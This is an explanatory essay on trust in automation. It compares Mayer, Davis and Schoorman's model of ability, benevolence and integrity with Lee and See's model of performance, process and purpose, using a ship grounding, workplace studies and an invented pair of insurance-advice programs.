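# Trust in Automation: Ability, Perceived Intent, and the Models of Mayer and of Lee and See

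## What it means to trust a machine

Trust in automation is a field of research on why people depend on machines, why they sometimes refuse to, and whether they are right. Much of its early evidence comes from factories, cockpits and ships. Someone who depends on a machine may worry that it can't do the job, or that it does the job for the benefit of someone else, usually the company that made it.

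An invented example shows the difference between doubting a machine's ability and doubting its intent. Two programs give advice on insurance, and each gives bad advice in 10 cases out of 100. The erratic program makes its mistakes at random, and they cost the customer 50 on average, or 500 in total per 100 customers. The slanted program makes its mistakes where its maker earns the most commission, and they cost 300 on average, or 3,000 per 100 customers. Although the error rates are equal, only the slanted program's mistakes benefit anyone, and they benefit its maker at the customer's expense.

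A customer who added up losses instead of counting mistakes would detect the slanted program without considering anyone's motives. But few people buy enough insurance to do this. Someone choosing a single policy can't use the error rate to decide between the programs, but it does help to know who earns the commission.

### Misuse and disuse

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later research builds on, defines automation as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". Both insurance programs fit this definition. The customer is the trustor, the party who trusts, and the trustee is the person, organisation or machine she trusts. Trustworthiness means the qualities of the trustee that would justify trust, and a trustor can misjudge them. Reliance is behaviour, so a customer who buys the policy the program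 recommends has relied on the program, whatever she thinks of it.

Lee and See describe two ways reliance can go wrong, using terms from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. "Misuse" does not imply malice here, and the people who misuse a machine in this sense are usually the ones harmed.

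The standard case of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995 with 1,509 people aboard. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the cable to the ship's GPS antenna came apart about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading and ignores wind and current. It chirped for one second and displayed "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the console where the officers sat. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the autopilot's makers had not programmed it to check for the mark, so it kept steering by the estimates while the wind and sea pushed the ship off its track. When the ship struck the shoal, it was about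 17 miles from where the officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

The officers had several chances to notice the error. They plotted the ship's position by hand every hour, but with coordinates from the same GPS receiver, so the plotting verified nothing. Loran-C, an independent radio system, showed the true position at the site of the grounding. Lookouts reported red lights and later blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer took no action, and he told the captain he had seen a buoy that he had not seen, partly because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". The GPS had worked well for three and a half years, and the NTSB thought the officers may have concluded from this that they no longer needed to compare two sources. Lee and See write that the ship drifted for 24 hours, but according to the NTSB, the crew failed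 to notice the error for more than 34 hours, nearly the whole time since leaving Bermuda.

Trust seems to explain only part of this. The NTSB put the officers' overreliance first in its finding of probable cause, but the finding also covers poor training, deficient design and the second officer's failure to act on what he saw. The receiver had a switch for an external alarm, but the installer never connected it. The NTSB reckoned that with that alarm, the officers would have learned of the fault soon after leaving port. They would not have needed to trust the system any less.

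Lee and See's example of disuse is paper mills, where some operators rejected automatic controllers and so undermined their benefits. The example comes from Shoshana Zuboff's book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* (1988). Operators had learned over years to judge the process with their own senses. One man, whom Lee and See quote from the book, used to listen to the boiler and read the furnace by the colour of its fire. When the mills brought in computers, he and his colleagues had to work from a screen. A review of the book, *I wouldn't bank on IT*, describes the "crisis of trust" that followed in the pulp mills. Workers wondered what the symbols on the screen meant and what pressing a button really did, and they made do with closed-circuit television to watch the floors they used to walk. The move to computers could evidently produce misuse too. Another review, The Christian Science Monitor's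 *Computer transformations in the world of workers*, says some operators came to depend on the computer so completely that they could not recognise a problem on the floor unless it showed up on the screen.

Most of those doubts concern what the machine could do. But the Monitor also reports Zuboff's finding that managers tended to guard their own authority, and the reviewer expected most of them to welcome being able to watch and control their workers. An operator who refused to use a controller might have doubted either the controller or the people who installed it, and his refusal would look the same in both cases.

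### Two definitions of trust

How someone uses a machine is therefore a poor guide to what they think of it. Researchers have had to decide where between opinion and behavior to place "trust", and the two definitions they cite most place it at different points.

The older definition comes from management research. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions. This willingness rests on an expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the trustor, and it holds whether or not the trustor can monitor or control that party. Lee and See call this the most widely used and accepted definition, and count 203 citations of the article by April 2003. But they define trust as an attitude in which the trustor expects an agent to help her reach her goals when she is vulnerable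 and cannot be sure of the outcome.

The definitions also differ on what a person can trust. Mayer and colleagues limit trust to an identifiable party whom the trustor perceives as acting with volition. They argue that a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Under their 1995 definition, a customer can trust an insurance program only if she sees some kind of will in it, or if she is really thinking of the company behind it. In Lee and See's definition, the trusted agent can be a person or automation.

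Mayer and colleagues also argue that trust is more than predictability. Their example is a boss who always punishes whoever brings bad news. Employees can predict his behavior perfectly but don't want to make themselves vulnerable to him. Similarly, a customer who knew the commission rates could predict where the slanted program's advice would be bad, but would be no more willing to follow it.

To fit the definitions together, Lee and See use a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein. In this framework, a person's beliefs give rise to an attitude, which is an evaluation that is partly a matter of feeling. The attitude guides an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Suppose a customer believes that an insurance program has served her friends well and that its maker earns no commission. She comes to expect that it will help her find the right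 cover, and this attitude is trust in Lee and See's sense. She becomes willing to buy what it recommends without checking, and this willingness is trust in the sense of Mayer and colleagues. She then buys the policy, and this behaviour is reliance.

Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen (2024), in *Trust Us*, explain how an attitude leads to an intention. They argue that a person weighs the attitude against perceived risk, which they define as everything she thinks she might gain or lose without the machine's help. A driver may sincerely say that she trusts her navigation system to find the best route in rush hour and still take her usual road, because she thinks well of the system but better of the road she knows. Wisniewski and colleagues call the attitude "perceived trustworthiness" and reserve "trust" for the intention.

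This repair is helpful, though it departs slightly from the 1995 paper. Mayer and colleagues bring in perceived risk after trust. A person compares her trust with the risk of the situation and acts if the trust is greater. Wisniewski and colleagues bring in risk one step earlier, which requires reading "trust" in that passage as perceived trustworthiness. The original gives this reading some support, since in one place it calls the willingness to be vulnerable an "attitude". But anyone who asks people how willing they are to depend on a machine still has to decide whether the answer already accounts for the risk.

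### How the confusion spoils experiments

A researcher testing whether an explanation of how a program works makes people trust it more could be misled by counting how many follow its advice, because many other things affect that count. Lee and See list workload, awareness of the situation and self-confidence, and they point out that operators may trust a machine and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. A customer in a hurry may follow advice that she doubts, while an insurance expert may think the advice sound but prefer to choose for himself. The researcher would wrongly count the customer as trusting and the expert as distrustful.

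Wisniewski and colleagues note that a question such as "To what degree do you trust the AI?" measures an attitude, so people's answers may not match what they do. Lee and See cite a 2002 study in which Dzindolet and colleagues found that people were more likely to disuse automated aids than human ones, even though they said they preferred the automated aids.

Many questionnaires also mix items about trust itself with items about its possible grounds. Wisniewski and colleagues contrast "The algorithm helps me achieve my goals", which measures the attitude, with "I understand what the algorithm should do", which measures one possible ground for it. Adding such items into a single score can hide a loss of trust. Customers who are told exactly how the slanted program picks its policies will understand it better but think worse of it, so their score could stay the same while their trust collapsed.

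Misjudging why someone relies on a machine can lead to the wrong remedy. Wisniewski and colleagues describe a driver who has an accurate view of her outdated navigation system but follows it when she should not, because she thinks too little of her own judgement of the traffic. To an observer, she clearly seems to trust the machine too much, but teaching her about its faults would not help, since she already knows them.

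### Ability and intent before 1995

The chain begins with beliefs but doesn't specify what they are about. The insurance example suggests they are about ability and perceived intent. Ability is the skills and competence that let a trustee have influence in a particular domain. Perceived intent is what the trustor believes about the trustee's motives and principles. Both main models use three categories, which are ability, benevolence and integrity for Mayer and colleagues, and performance, process and purpose for Lee and See. The distinction between ability and intent is much older than either model.

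In a footnote, Mayer and colleagues trace the distinction between ability and intent to Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, where a speaker's credibility depends on how listeners judge his intelligence, his character and his goodwill towards them. Intelligence belongs to ability, and character and goodwill belong to intent. In 1953 Hovland, Janis and Kelley, who ran the Yale studies of how messages change attitudes, reduced credibility to two factors, expertise and trustworthiness. They assessed trustworthiness by whether the speaker had a motive to lie, which makes their use of the word narrower than the usual one in this field, which includes ability. Deutsch wrote in 1960 that a person who trusts another to bring about some good result must have confidence that the other has "the ability and intention to produce it".

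Not every scholar separated ability from intent. In the list of earlier work that Mayer and colleagues compiled, Strickland in 1958 and Solomon in 1960 name only benevolence, while Butler in 1991 names ten conditions of trust, from availability to receptivity. The scholars who did separate the two were saying what trust ought to rest on or sorting what they had observed, so their agreement is weak evidence that an ordinary customer judges an adviser's ability and intent separately.

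Barber's 1983 version is the closest to the insurance case. Lee and See quote him on two expectations that people can have of one another: technically competent performance of a role, and fiduciary duty, which is the obligation to put someone else's interests above one's own. Because the slanted program errs exactly as often as its rival, a customer who expects only competence has no particular complaint against it, but one who expects fiduciary duty has been cheated.

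## Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's model: ability, benevolence and integrity

Barber's fiduciary duty covers two failings that a customer may want to distinguish. An insurance broker may not care what happens to her, or he may work by rules that she finds unacceptable. Mayer and colleagues call the first a lack of benevolence and the second a lack of integrity. In their 1995 model, ability, benevolence and integrity are the three factors that make a trustee trustworthy.

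Mayer, Davis and Schoorman wrote about trust between two people in an organisation, such as a manager and an employee. The trustor starts with a general readiness to trust people, then forms a view of the other person's ability, benevolence and integrity. Together these produce trust, meaning a willingness to be vulnerable to him. If her trust outweighs the risk of the situation, she acts on it, and the outcome changes her view of him. Mayer and colleagues made six propositions about these steps but did not test them in the article.

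### Propensity to trust

Mayer and colleagues call a person's general readiness to trust others "propensity to trust". They treat it as a stable trait that differs with personality, upbringing and culture. Some people repeatedly trust when most would see no reason to, and some hardly trust anyone. Proposition 1 is that a trustor with a higher propensity will trust a trustee more before she knows anything about him.

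Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, measured propensity by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as "Most salespeople are honest in describing their products." Someone who agrees will presumably be inclined to trust a new broker, but her propensity can't explain why she trusts some brokers more than others.

### The three factors

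Proposition 2 is that trust depends on the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity, as the trustor perceives them, and on her propensity to trust.

Ability is specific to a domain. Mayer and colleagues describe an employee who is excellent at technical analysis but has little skill with people. His colleagues may trust him with the analysis but not with a first call to an important customer. Ability also depends on circumstances, because it includes influence as well as skill. If a company's top management changes its philosophy, a mentor there may become less able to advance someone's career, even though he knows as much as before.

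Benevolence is directed at a particular trustor. For example, a mentor wants to help his protégé even though he isn't required to and gets no outside reward. A broker's generosity to charities does not show benevolence towards his customer. A manager can be benevolent towards one employee by giving her resources at other people's expense.

Integrity means that the trustee keeps to principles that the trustor finds acceptable. People judge it from the trustee's past behaviour, what others say about them, their sense of justice and whether their actions match their words. Consistency alone is not enough, since a person can be consistently selfish. By Mayer and colleagues' definition, someone whose only principle is to seek profit at all costs lacks integrity unless the trustor accepts that principle. Two people can therefore judge the same trustee's integrity differently.

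The boss who "shoots the messenger" is likewise predictable but not trusted. Mayer and colleagues add that someone may behave well for external reasons. If strict controls make a colleague behave well, others can cooperate with him without trusting him, and they may be unwilling to depend on him once the controls are gone.

Mayer and colleagues use the choice of a mentor to show why no single factor is enough. Suppose an employee is considering a senior manager who knows the profession, the company and its politics. He is able to help her, but he may not do so. If he is known for dealing honourably but lacks that knowledge, he won't be a useful mentor. Even if he has both ability and integrity, she may hesitate to tell him about her mistakes, because a manager with no attachment to her might use the information to benefit the company at her expense. A manager who means well but lacks ability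 might damage her career by telling the wrong people about her mistakes.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman expect the importance of the factors to change over time. A new employee can learn about a manager's integrity by watching him and asking around, but she has had few dealings with him that would show how he feels about her. They therefore propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship, before the trustor has meaningful evidence of benevolence (Proposition 3), and that benevolence matters more as the relationship develops (Proposition 4).

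### From trust to action

A person takes a risk only when she acts on her willingness to take one, and Mayer and colleagues call such an act "risk taking in relationship". A supervisor takes such a risk when she lets an employee handle an important account. An employee takes one when he neglects part of his formal job to finish a project that matters to his manager, because his appraisal will suffer if the manager doesn't allow for the neglected work. Proposition 5 is that whether someone takes the risk depends on both her trust and the risk she perceives.

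Perceived risk here covers only the gains and losses that the trustor thinks likely for reasons other than her relationship with the trustee. A customer buying home insurance would include the chance and cost of a flood, but not the broker's honesty, which already counts towards her trust. She may trust a broker enough to let them choose her travel insurance, but not enough to let them choose her life insurance.

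Mayer and colleagues also regard monitoring as a sign that someone is not taking a risk. A customer who checks each policy elsewhere before following a broker's advice is hardly vulnerable to the broker.

Proposition 6 is that the outcome leads the trustor to revise her view of the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity. If a manager delegates a critical task and the employee does it badly, she may blame any of the three, "depending upon the situation". Mayer, Davis and Schoorman don't explain how she decides which one to blame. A customer with one bad insurance policy has the same difficulty, because an incompetent broker or a self-serving one could have sold it to her.

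A person may have to take a risk on someone before she has any evidence about him. Mayer and colleagues point out that an employee may learn how a manager treats vulnerable people only by becoming vulnerable to him. They compare this early trust to blind faith.

### A field test in a plastics factory

Mayer and Davis tested parts of the model over 14 months at a small plastics manufacturer in the rural midwestern United States. The trustee was the company's top management. In focus groups, employees complained that performance appraisals did not reflect their work and that better work did not bring better rewards. Mayer and Davis reasoned that an employee who makes an extra effort is vulnerable to whoever is responsible for the appraisals.

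They surveyed production staff three times, with 166, 170 and 193 participants. In the nine months between the last two surveys, top management introduced a new appraisal system. Employees now rated themselves as well, and each had to meet with the supervisor to reconcile the two ratings before the supervisor submitted the result. The company reviewed people on the anniversary of their hiring, so by the last survey some had been through the new system and others had not. Month of hiring should have little to do with trust in management, so this was close to random assignment.

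Only 79 people completed usable surveys both before and after the change. Trust, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose by 0.36 among the 22 who had gone through the new appraisal and by 0.03 among the 57 who had not. The effect was statistically significant. Mayer and Davis found no sign that trust had been changing at different rates in the two groups during the five months before the change.

However, they had also predicted that perceived ability, benevolence and integrity would each rise, and none rose significantly. They suggest that each employee combined the factors in their own way, so trust could rise without a clear rise in any one factor. A simpler explanation is that the study was too small. After adjusting for earlier scores, age, tenure, gender and propensity, the new system raised trust by an estimated 0.32 points, perceived benevolence by 0.32, integrity by 0.30 and ability by 0.25.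 These effects are similar, and with only 22 people in one group, luck may largely explain why the effect on trust reached significance while those on benevolence and integrity narrowly missed it.

Mayer and Davis then used 185 responses from the last survey to examine how employees' opinions of the appraisal system were related to their trust in management. They found that the three factors accounted for the entire relationship. Trust was 0.15 points higher for each additional point of perceived ability, 0.23 for benevolence and 0.30 for integrity. But all of these answers came from the same survey, so they can't show whether employees trusted management because they thought it benevolent or thought it benevolent because they already trusted it.

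The measure of trust was also weak, with only four items and an internal consistency of about 0.6, compared with 0.82 in an earlier study. One item was whether employees would give top management "complete control over my future in this company", which seems a lot to expect even of a trusting employee. Mayer and Davis also could not check whether the people who had gone through the new appraisal had received bigger raises than before, though management assured them that its policy on raises had not changed.

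### How the factors combine

Mayer and colleagues give no formula for combining ability, benevolence and integrity into trust. Mayer and Davis call the combination "idiosyncratic", meaning that it differs between people and situations. Yet the way someone combines the factors can determine whether they take a risk.

Suppose a customer rates an insurance broker from 0 to 1 on each factor. She gives him 0.9 for ability because he knows the market, 0.8 for integrity because he discloses his commission and keeps to rules she accepts, and 0.2 for benevolence because he takes no particular interest in her. Leaving aside her propensity to trust, suppose also that she lets him choose her policy only if her trust exceeds a risk threshold of 0.5. If her trust is the average of the three ratings, it is 0.63, and she lets him choose. If it is their product, 0.14, or the lowest rating, 0.2, she chooses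 the policy herself.

The product is stricter than it looks, because multiplying numbers below 1 makes them smaller. A broker with 0.75 on every factor would score 0.42 and also fail. Taking the cube root returns the product to the original scale, and the first broker then scores 0.52 and just passes. The formulas differ more fundamentally when benevolence falls to zero. The average is still 0.57, so ability and integrity can make up for a complete lack of benevolence, but the product is zero with or without the cube root.

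The 1995 text fits a product or minimum of the three ratings better than an average. After the mentor example, Mayer and colleagues conclude that "a perceived lack of any of the three factors" can undermine trust. But they don't seem to mean a strict minimum, because they allow that meaningful trust can develop when the factors are not all high. They imagine a capable manager who treats other people dishonourably but has always been good to one employee. The employee may see no reason to doubt him, or she may wonder when he will betray her too. They think her decision depends partly on her propensity to trust. A product-like rule probably fits this best, since a low rating would reduce her trust without determining it alone.

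Researchers who test the model by ordinary regression assume a weighted sum, which behaves like the average. Mayer and Davis did the same in their path analysis, despite calling the combination idiosyncratic. By their estimates, a manager who loses two points on benevolence loses 0.46 points of trust, and can regain nearly all of it by gaining one and a half points on integrity. A 2007 meta-analysis by Colquitt, Scott and LePine found that each factor has its own positive relationship with trust, but this doesn't establish that one factor can entirely replace another.

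*Effects of benevolence, integrity, and ability on trust‐in‐supervisor* reports a survey of employees in Malaysia. Ability and integrity compensated for each other only when employees saw their supervisor as benevolent, a pattern that would not appear if trust were simply the sum of the three.

Frazier, Tupper and Fainshmidt (2016), in *The path(s) to employee trust in direct supervisor*, asked which combinations of high ratings for ability, benevolence and integrity were sufficient for high trust. In new relationships, the combination they found was all three. In established relationships, ability and integrity were enough, and so were ability and benevolence if the employee had a high propensity to trust. Benevolence and integrity could partly replace each other, but ability was part of every combination.

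This fits poorly with Propositions 3 and 4. Mayer and colleagues expected benevolence to matter more with time, but Frazier and colleagues found a combination that led to high trust without high benevolence only in established relationships. The results don't refute the propositions, because a list of sufficient combinations doesn't measure how much each factor contributes. When they revisited their model in 2007, Schoorman, Mayer and Davis had already called for more research on the time frames in which each factor contributes to trust.

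The most direct evidence that these factors combine as a product comes from four investment-game experiments in Zheng et al.'s *When Does Competence Matter* (2023), which uses "character" to mean benevolence and integrity together. In the first experiment, 328 students each had an imaginary €10 and could pass any part of it to a receiver, which was really a computer program. If the receiver then solved a number puzzle, the money grew eightfold. If it failed, the money was lost. The receiver was set in advance either to share half of any profit or to keep everything, but the students weren't told which. Before choosing an amount, each student saw how the receiver had done on earlier puzzles and whether it had shared in an earlier game.

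When the receiver had shared before, a good record on puzzles raised the average amount from €3.11 to €4.29. When the receiver had kept everything, a good record made almost no difference: the average was €2.06 for poor solvers and €1.98 for good ones. Ability raised trust only when the receiver had also shown good character, roughly as expected if the two factors multiply.

But the rules of the game partly explain this. A student got money back only if the receiver both solved the puzzle and shared, so anyone calculating the expected return would have multiplied the two probabilities. The rules don't explain why students gave more to a receiver that had shared even when it was bad at puzzles and its record suggested they would get nothing back.

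In their last experiment, with 500 people and lottery tickets in place of money, Zheng et al. added a safeguard that made even selfish receivers return a quarter of the profit. A good record on puzzles now raised the average number of tickets from 3.29 to 4.79 for selfish receivers and from 3.79 to 5.15 for generous ones. These gains are nearly equal, as they would be if people added the two factors together.

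Zheng et al. think this explains why surveys in organisations tend to support a sum. Companies screen out the least competent applicants, and rules and norms restrain the least honest employees, so few people in these surveys face a trustee who is very low in competence or honesty. If they are right, a customer might well judge a closely regulated broker by the sum of the broker's qualities, but might not judge an unsupervised one that way.

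### Who or what can be a trustee

The model applies only if the trustor perceives the trustee as acting with volition. The farmer does not perceive the weather that way. Mayer and colleagues answer the objection that he trusts the meteorologists by arguing that meteorologists only supply information about the weather and do not control it, so his opinion of their accuracy affects the risk he perceives.

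If a customer sees an insurance program as a mere instrument, like a thermometer, its accuracy affects only how risky a policy seems to her. It would make no sense to rate the program's benevolence or integrity.

However, the condition is met if the trustor perceives the trustee as having a will, whether or not it has one. Two customers could use the same program and only one see it as a possible trustee. *Artificial Intelligence, Trust, and Perceptions of Agency*, a theoretical working paper, describes the same assumption in research on trust among humans, where trust is undefined unless people see the trustee as able to think, plan and act. It says that people often see modern AI as having more agency than other technologies but less than humans. The journal version adds that the more agency people see in an AI, the more its own perceived trustworthiness matters relative to its designer's.

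A trustee can also be a group or an organisation. Mayer and Davis treated a company's top management as a trustee because it was an identifiable group whose actions affected the employees. They think employees of a small company may see no difference between the organisation and the people who run it. In a large company it is harder to tell who decided what, and employees may come to see the organisation as a trustee separate from its managers. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis stressed in 2007 that researchers should specify whom or what their subjects are trusting. Someone who says she trusts an insurance program might mean the program, the company or the people who wrote the rules.

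Mayer, Davis and Schoorman also clarified what a lack of trust is. If trust is a willingness to be vulnerable, its lowest point is complete unwillingness, so a separate concept of distrust is unnecessary. One customer may refuse to risk anything on a program because she thinks it is useless, and another because she thinks it is cheating her. Both then have zero trust in it. To find out which customer doubts the program's ability and which doubts its intent, a researcher has to ask about the factors separately.

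An example from the 1995 article suggests how a customer might decide whom to blame for a machine's advice. A middle manager makes a decision that seems inconsistent with his earlier ones, and his employees begin to question his integrity. They stop when they learn that he was following orders from above and had no choice. A customer who discovers that the slanted program recommends whatever pays its maker the most could reason in the same way. The program did what its maker designed it to do, so she has reason to question the maker's integrity rather than the program's.

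## Lee and See's model: performance, process and purpose

Lee and See organise their model of trust in automation around what a machine does (performance), how it works (process) and why someone built it (purpose). To blame the maker for the slanted program's advice, a customer has to find out that the program ranks policies by commission (process) and then infer why the maker built it that way (purpose).

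### From behaviour to intention

Performance is the machine's present and past operation, including its reliability and its ability at the task. The customer can observe some of it in the policies the program recommends to her and her friends. Process is how well the machine's algorithms suit the situation and can achieve the user's goals. It concerns the machine in general rather than any single action, so she usually has to infer it. Purpose concerns the intentions behind the machine, which are furthest from what she can observe.

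Lee and See describe performance, process and purpose as levels of "attributional abstraction". An attribution explains an action by a cause such as a skill, a rule or a motive, and becomes more abstract as it moves from the action towards the motive. Another dimension of the model, level of detail, describes what exactly the person trusts, which could be the whole insurance program, only its section on home insurance, or only one setting within that section.

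Trust can begin at any of the three levels. Rempel, Holmes and Zanna, who studied close relationships, argued in 1985 that partners first trust each other because they are predictable, then because they are dependable, and finally out of faith in each other's motives. Muir predicted in 1987 that trust in machines would develop in the same order. But when Muir and Moray later tested operators who had read a description of what their machine was for, the operators began with faith and only afterwards judged the machine's dependability and predictability. Lee and See conclude that trust starts from whatever information is available. A new user often has no record of performance but does have a statement of purpose, which for an insurance program is probably an advertisement.

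### Inferring one level from another

A customer who has seen only good recommendations may infer that the program compares policies sensibly, and then that its maker wanted to help people like her. Conversely, if she learns that a consumer charity made the program, she may expect it to rank policies by value and so give good advice.

Trust suffers when such inferences conflict with what she observes, which Lee and See call poor correspondence. She might read on the program's website that it ranks policies by value for money, but keep finding better ones elsewhere. Trust also suffers when two levels contradict each other, which they call poor coherence. She might see the program advertised as working only for its customers, then read in the small print that it ranks policies by commission. She would then have a reason to doubt the program before receiving any advice. Lee and See cite Gabarro's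 1978 research on managers, which found that trust suffered especially when managers' actions did not fit the intentions they conveyed.

Lee and See also cite evidence that trust is more stable when it has several bases, and that trust based on someone's motives is less fragile than trust based only on reliable behaviour. But an inferred basis adds less support than it appears to. If a customer infers process and purpose from good performance, all three beliefs depend on one kind of evidence. If performance then worsens, she has no separate evidence to rely on, as she would if she had read the maker's accounts.

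A customer can also infer the wrong purpose from the start. The two insurance programs have equal error rates, so if she only counts good and bad advice, she will infer the same purpose for both. To tell their purposes apart, she would have to notice that the slanted program makes its mistakes where commission is high.

### How well the bases match ability, integrity and benevolence

Lee and See match performance with ability, process with integrity, and purpose with benevolence. To support this, they sort the factors of trust from 14 earlier works under their three headings. Mayer and colleagues had sorted some of the same factors in 1995, but the two groupings differ. Sitkin and Roth's "value congruence" is the fit between an employee's values and those of the organisation. Mayer and colleagues treat it as part of integrity, but Lee and See assign it to purpose. Mayer and colleagues also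 place reliability, one of Mishra's factors, under integrity, while Lee and See place it under performance.

The two models classify values differently, but both treat them as part of perceived intent. Only one treats reliability that way, while the other treats it as part of ability. A broker who is unreliable because he breaks promises lacks integrity, but an unreliable program usually just lacks ability. If an experiment showed that people trust a reliable machine more, the result would be evidence about intent under one model and about ability under the other.

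The two models also define benevolence differently. For Mayer and colleagues, it is wanting to do good to the trustor apart from any profit motive. Lee and See restate it as the extent to which the trustee's intentions and motivations are aligned with the trustor's. A broker who earns a fixed share of whatever he saves his customer has motives aligned with hers, but he may not care about her. Mayer and colleagues consider a similar case and argue that when a trustee's motives will clearly lead him to do what the trustor wants, the two can cooperate without trust, because she is hardly vulnerable to him.

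Lee and See's "purpose" is easier to apply to a machine than Mayer's "benevolence". It would be odd to say that an insurance program wants to do good to anyone, but its maker can have an incentive to serve the customer. That incentive could change without the customer knowing, whereas a mentor who is attached to his protégé would presumably go on helping her even if his incentives changed.

Integrity changes more when it becomes process. Lee and See describe process between people as consistent action in keeping with acceptable principles. For automation, they expect an operator to trust algorithms that she can understand and that seem capable of achieving her goals. Neither condition requires an acceptable principle. A customer can understand a ranking based on commission without finding it acceptable, and whether an algorithm can achieve her goals is largely a question of ability. A program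 that estimates flood risk from an outdated map has a poor process, even if nobody acted dishonestly.

Information about process can still reveal a principle, as when a customer learns about the commission. So if people trust an algorithm more after a researcher explains it to them, the researcher has to ask whether the explanation changed their view of the algorithm's competence or of its maker's honesty.

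Purpose differs most from the factor it replaces, benevolence. Lee and See define performance and process by the operator's goals, but purpose by how far people use the automation "within the realm of the designer's intent". This may make no difference in a cockpit, since the autopilot's maker and the pilot both want the plane to stay on course. But the slanted program's maker intended people to type in their details and buy what it recommends. A customer who does so is using the program as its designer intended, so it scores high on purpose, but it scores low on benevolence because the maker profits at her expense.

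A program can also get a low score for purpose when its maker wishes the user well. Suppose the maker of the erratic program takes no commission and built it only for home insurance. If a customer uses it to insure a boat, she goes outside the designer's intent, so the program scores low for purpose even though the maker's goodwill towards her hasn't changed.

Lee and See's discussion of purpose goes beyond this definition. They also connect purpose with the perception that the trustee has a positive orientation towards the trustor, and with whether the trustee has a motive to lie. The slanted program fails both tests. "Purpose" therefore covers both proper use and goodwill, but a question such as "Do you know what this system is for?" measures only whether the customer knows its intended use. She could answer yes because she knows that the program is for earning commission.

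### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Lee and See graph trust against capability, with a diagonal line where the two are equal. Above the diagonal is overtrust, which may lead to misuse, and below it is distrust, which may lead to disuse. "Distrust" here only means less trust than the machine's capability warrants, so someone could have a fairly high opinion of an excellent machine and still distrust it.

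To put numbers on the graph, suppose a customer's trust in a program is the number of good recommendations she expects from it in every 100. The erratic program gives 90. If she expects 90, her trust is calibrated. If she expects 98, she overtrusts it by 8, and if she expects 70, she distrusts it by 20. Real trust is an attitude with no natural unit. A researcher who asks people to rate their trust from 1 to 7 can't tell which rating matches 90 good recommendations, but can check whether the ratings rise and fall with the machine's capability.

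Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the insurance programs on the market give between 50 and 95 good recommendations in 100, a customer who thinks they are all much the same might expect 70 from the worst and 75 from the best. Her trust then varies by only 5 across programs whose capability varies by 45. She overtrusts the worst program by 20 and distrusts the best by 20. If her expectations rise evenly between those points, she is right about a program that gives 72 or 73.

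Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular part of the machine or a particular time. With high functional specificity, a person's trust in each function or mode reflects what that function or mode can do. Suppose a program gives 98 good recommendations in 100 for car insurance but 70 for travel insurance. A customer who uses both equally gets 84 on average. If she expects 84 from each, her trust is calibrated to the program as a whole, but she distrusts its car insurance advice, expecting 14 too few good recommendations in 100, and overtrusts its travel insurance advice, expecting 14 too many.

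Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in capability from moment to moment. A program might give 95 good recommendations in most weeks but only 60 in the one week in ten when insurers change their prices. Its long-run average is then 91.5, so a customer whose trust reflects only that average overtrusts it by more than 30 in the bad weeks. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* made a similar mistake when they judged the GPS receiver by its years of good service. Functional specificity would also have helped them, since the receiver was accurate in satellite mode and inaccurate in dead reckoning, but they would still have had to notice which mode it was in.

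Lee and See also label the capability axis of their graph "trustworthiness", as if the two were the same, which causes a problem for comparing ability and intent. The erratic and slanted programs both give 90 good recommendations, so a customer who expects 90 from each is perfectly calibrated, even though the slanted program costs customers six times as much. Measuring capability as success in achieving the user's goals could fix this, and it fits Lee and See's definition of performance. The two programs would then be far apart on the axis, though a customer with a single policy still could not distinguish them.

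### How information becomes trust

Giving a customer the right information doesn't guarantee that she will trust the right program. Lee and See describe three processes by which people turn information into trust: analytic, analogical and affective.

In the analytic process, a person reasons from evidence about probabilities, costs and benefits. A customer might calculate that the erratic program's mistakes cost 5 per policy on average, which is less than a broker would charge. Lee and See consider this a useful standard for how much a person should trust, but they doubt that it describes how trust usually develops, because even expert decision makers seldom calculate this way.

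The analogical process requires less effort. A person puts the trustee in a category and trusts it as much as members of that category usually deserve. People trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation engineers go through. A customer might similarly trust an insurance program because she found it on her bank's website. People may also base this kind of trust on what others say. False alarms tend to make people slower to respond to warnings, but in an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller, which Lee and See cite, a rumour that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this. Trust of this kind can fall sharply when the category no longer applies. In a study by Malhotra and Murnighan, trust based on binding contracts declined substantially once the contracts were removed.

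In the affective process, a person senses through her emotions that a trustee has met or violated her expectations, including ones she never put into words. Lee and See consider trust ultimately an affective response, and think feelings influence analysis more than the reverse.

Their evidence for this comes largely from general research on decision-making. In gambling experiments by Bechara and colleagues, healthy participants' skin conductance changed before they made risky choices, which is a physical sign of emotion. They began to avoid those choices before they could identify them as risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex responded to immediate prospects, neglected long-term consequences and did much worse. These experiments suggest that emotion helps people decide under uncertainty, but they did not test whether it makes trust in a machine more accurate.

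Research on websites suggests that it may not. Fogg and colleagues surveyed more than 1,400 people and found that a site's credibility depended heavily on features such as a fast response, a physical address and photographs of the organisation. The maker of the slanted program could supply all of these.

### The closed loop of trust and reliance

Lee and See draw the full model as a loop because what a person learns about a machine depends partly on whether she uses it. She gets information about the machine from a display or from other people, and the beliefs she forms from it give rise to trust. Whether she then intends to rely on the machine depends on her trust, her workload, the risk she perceives, her confidence in her own skill and the effort of switching the machine on. A mistake in setting up the machine may still prevent her from carrying out her intention. If she does rely on the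 machine, she sees how it performs, which informs her next decision.

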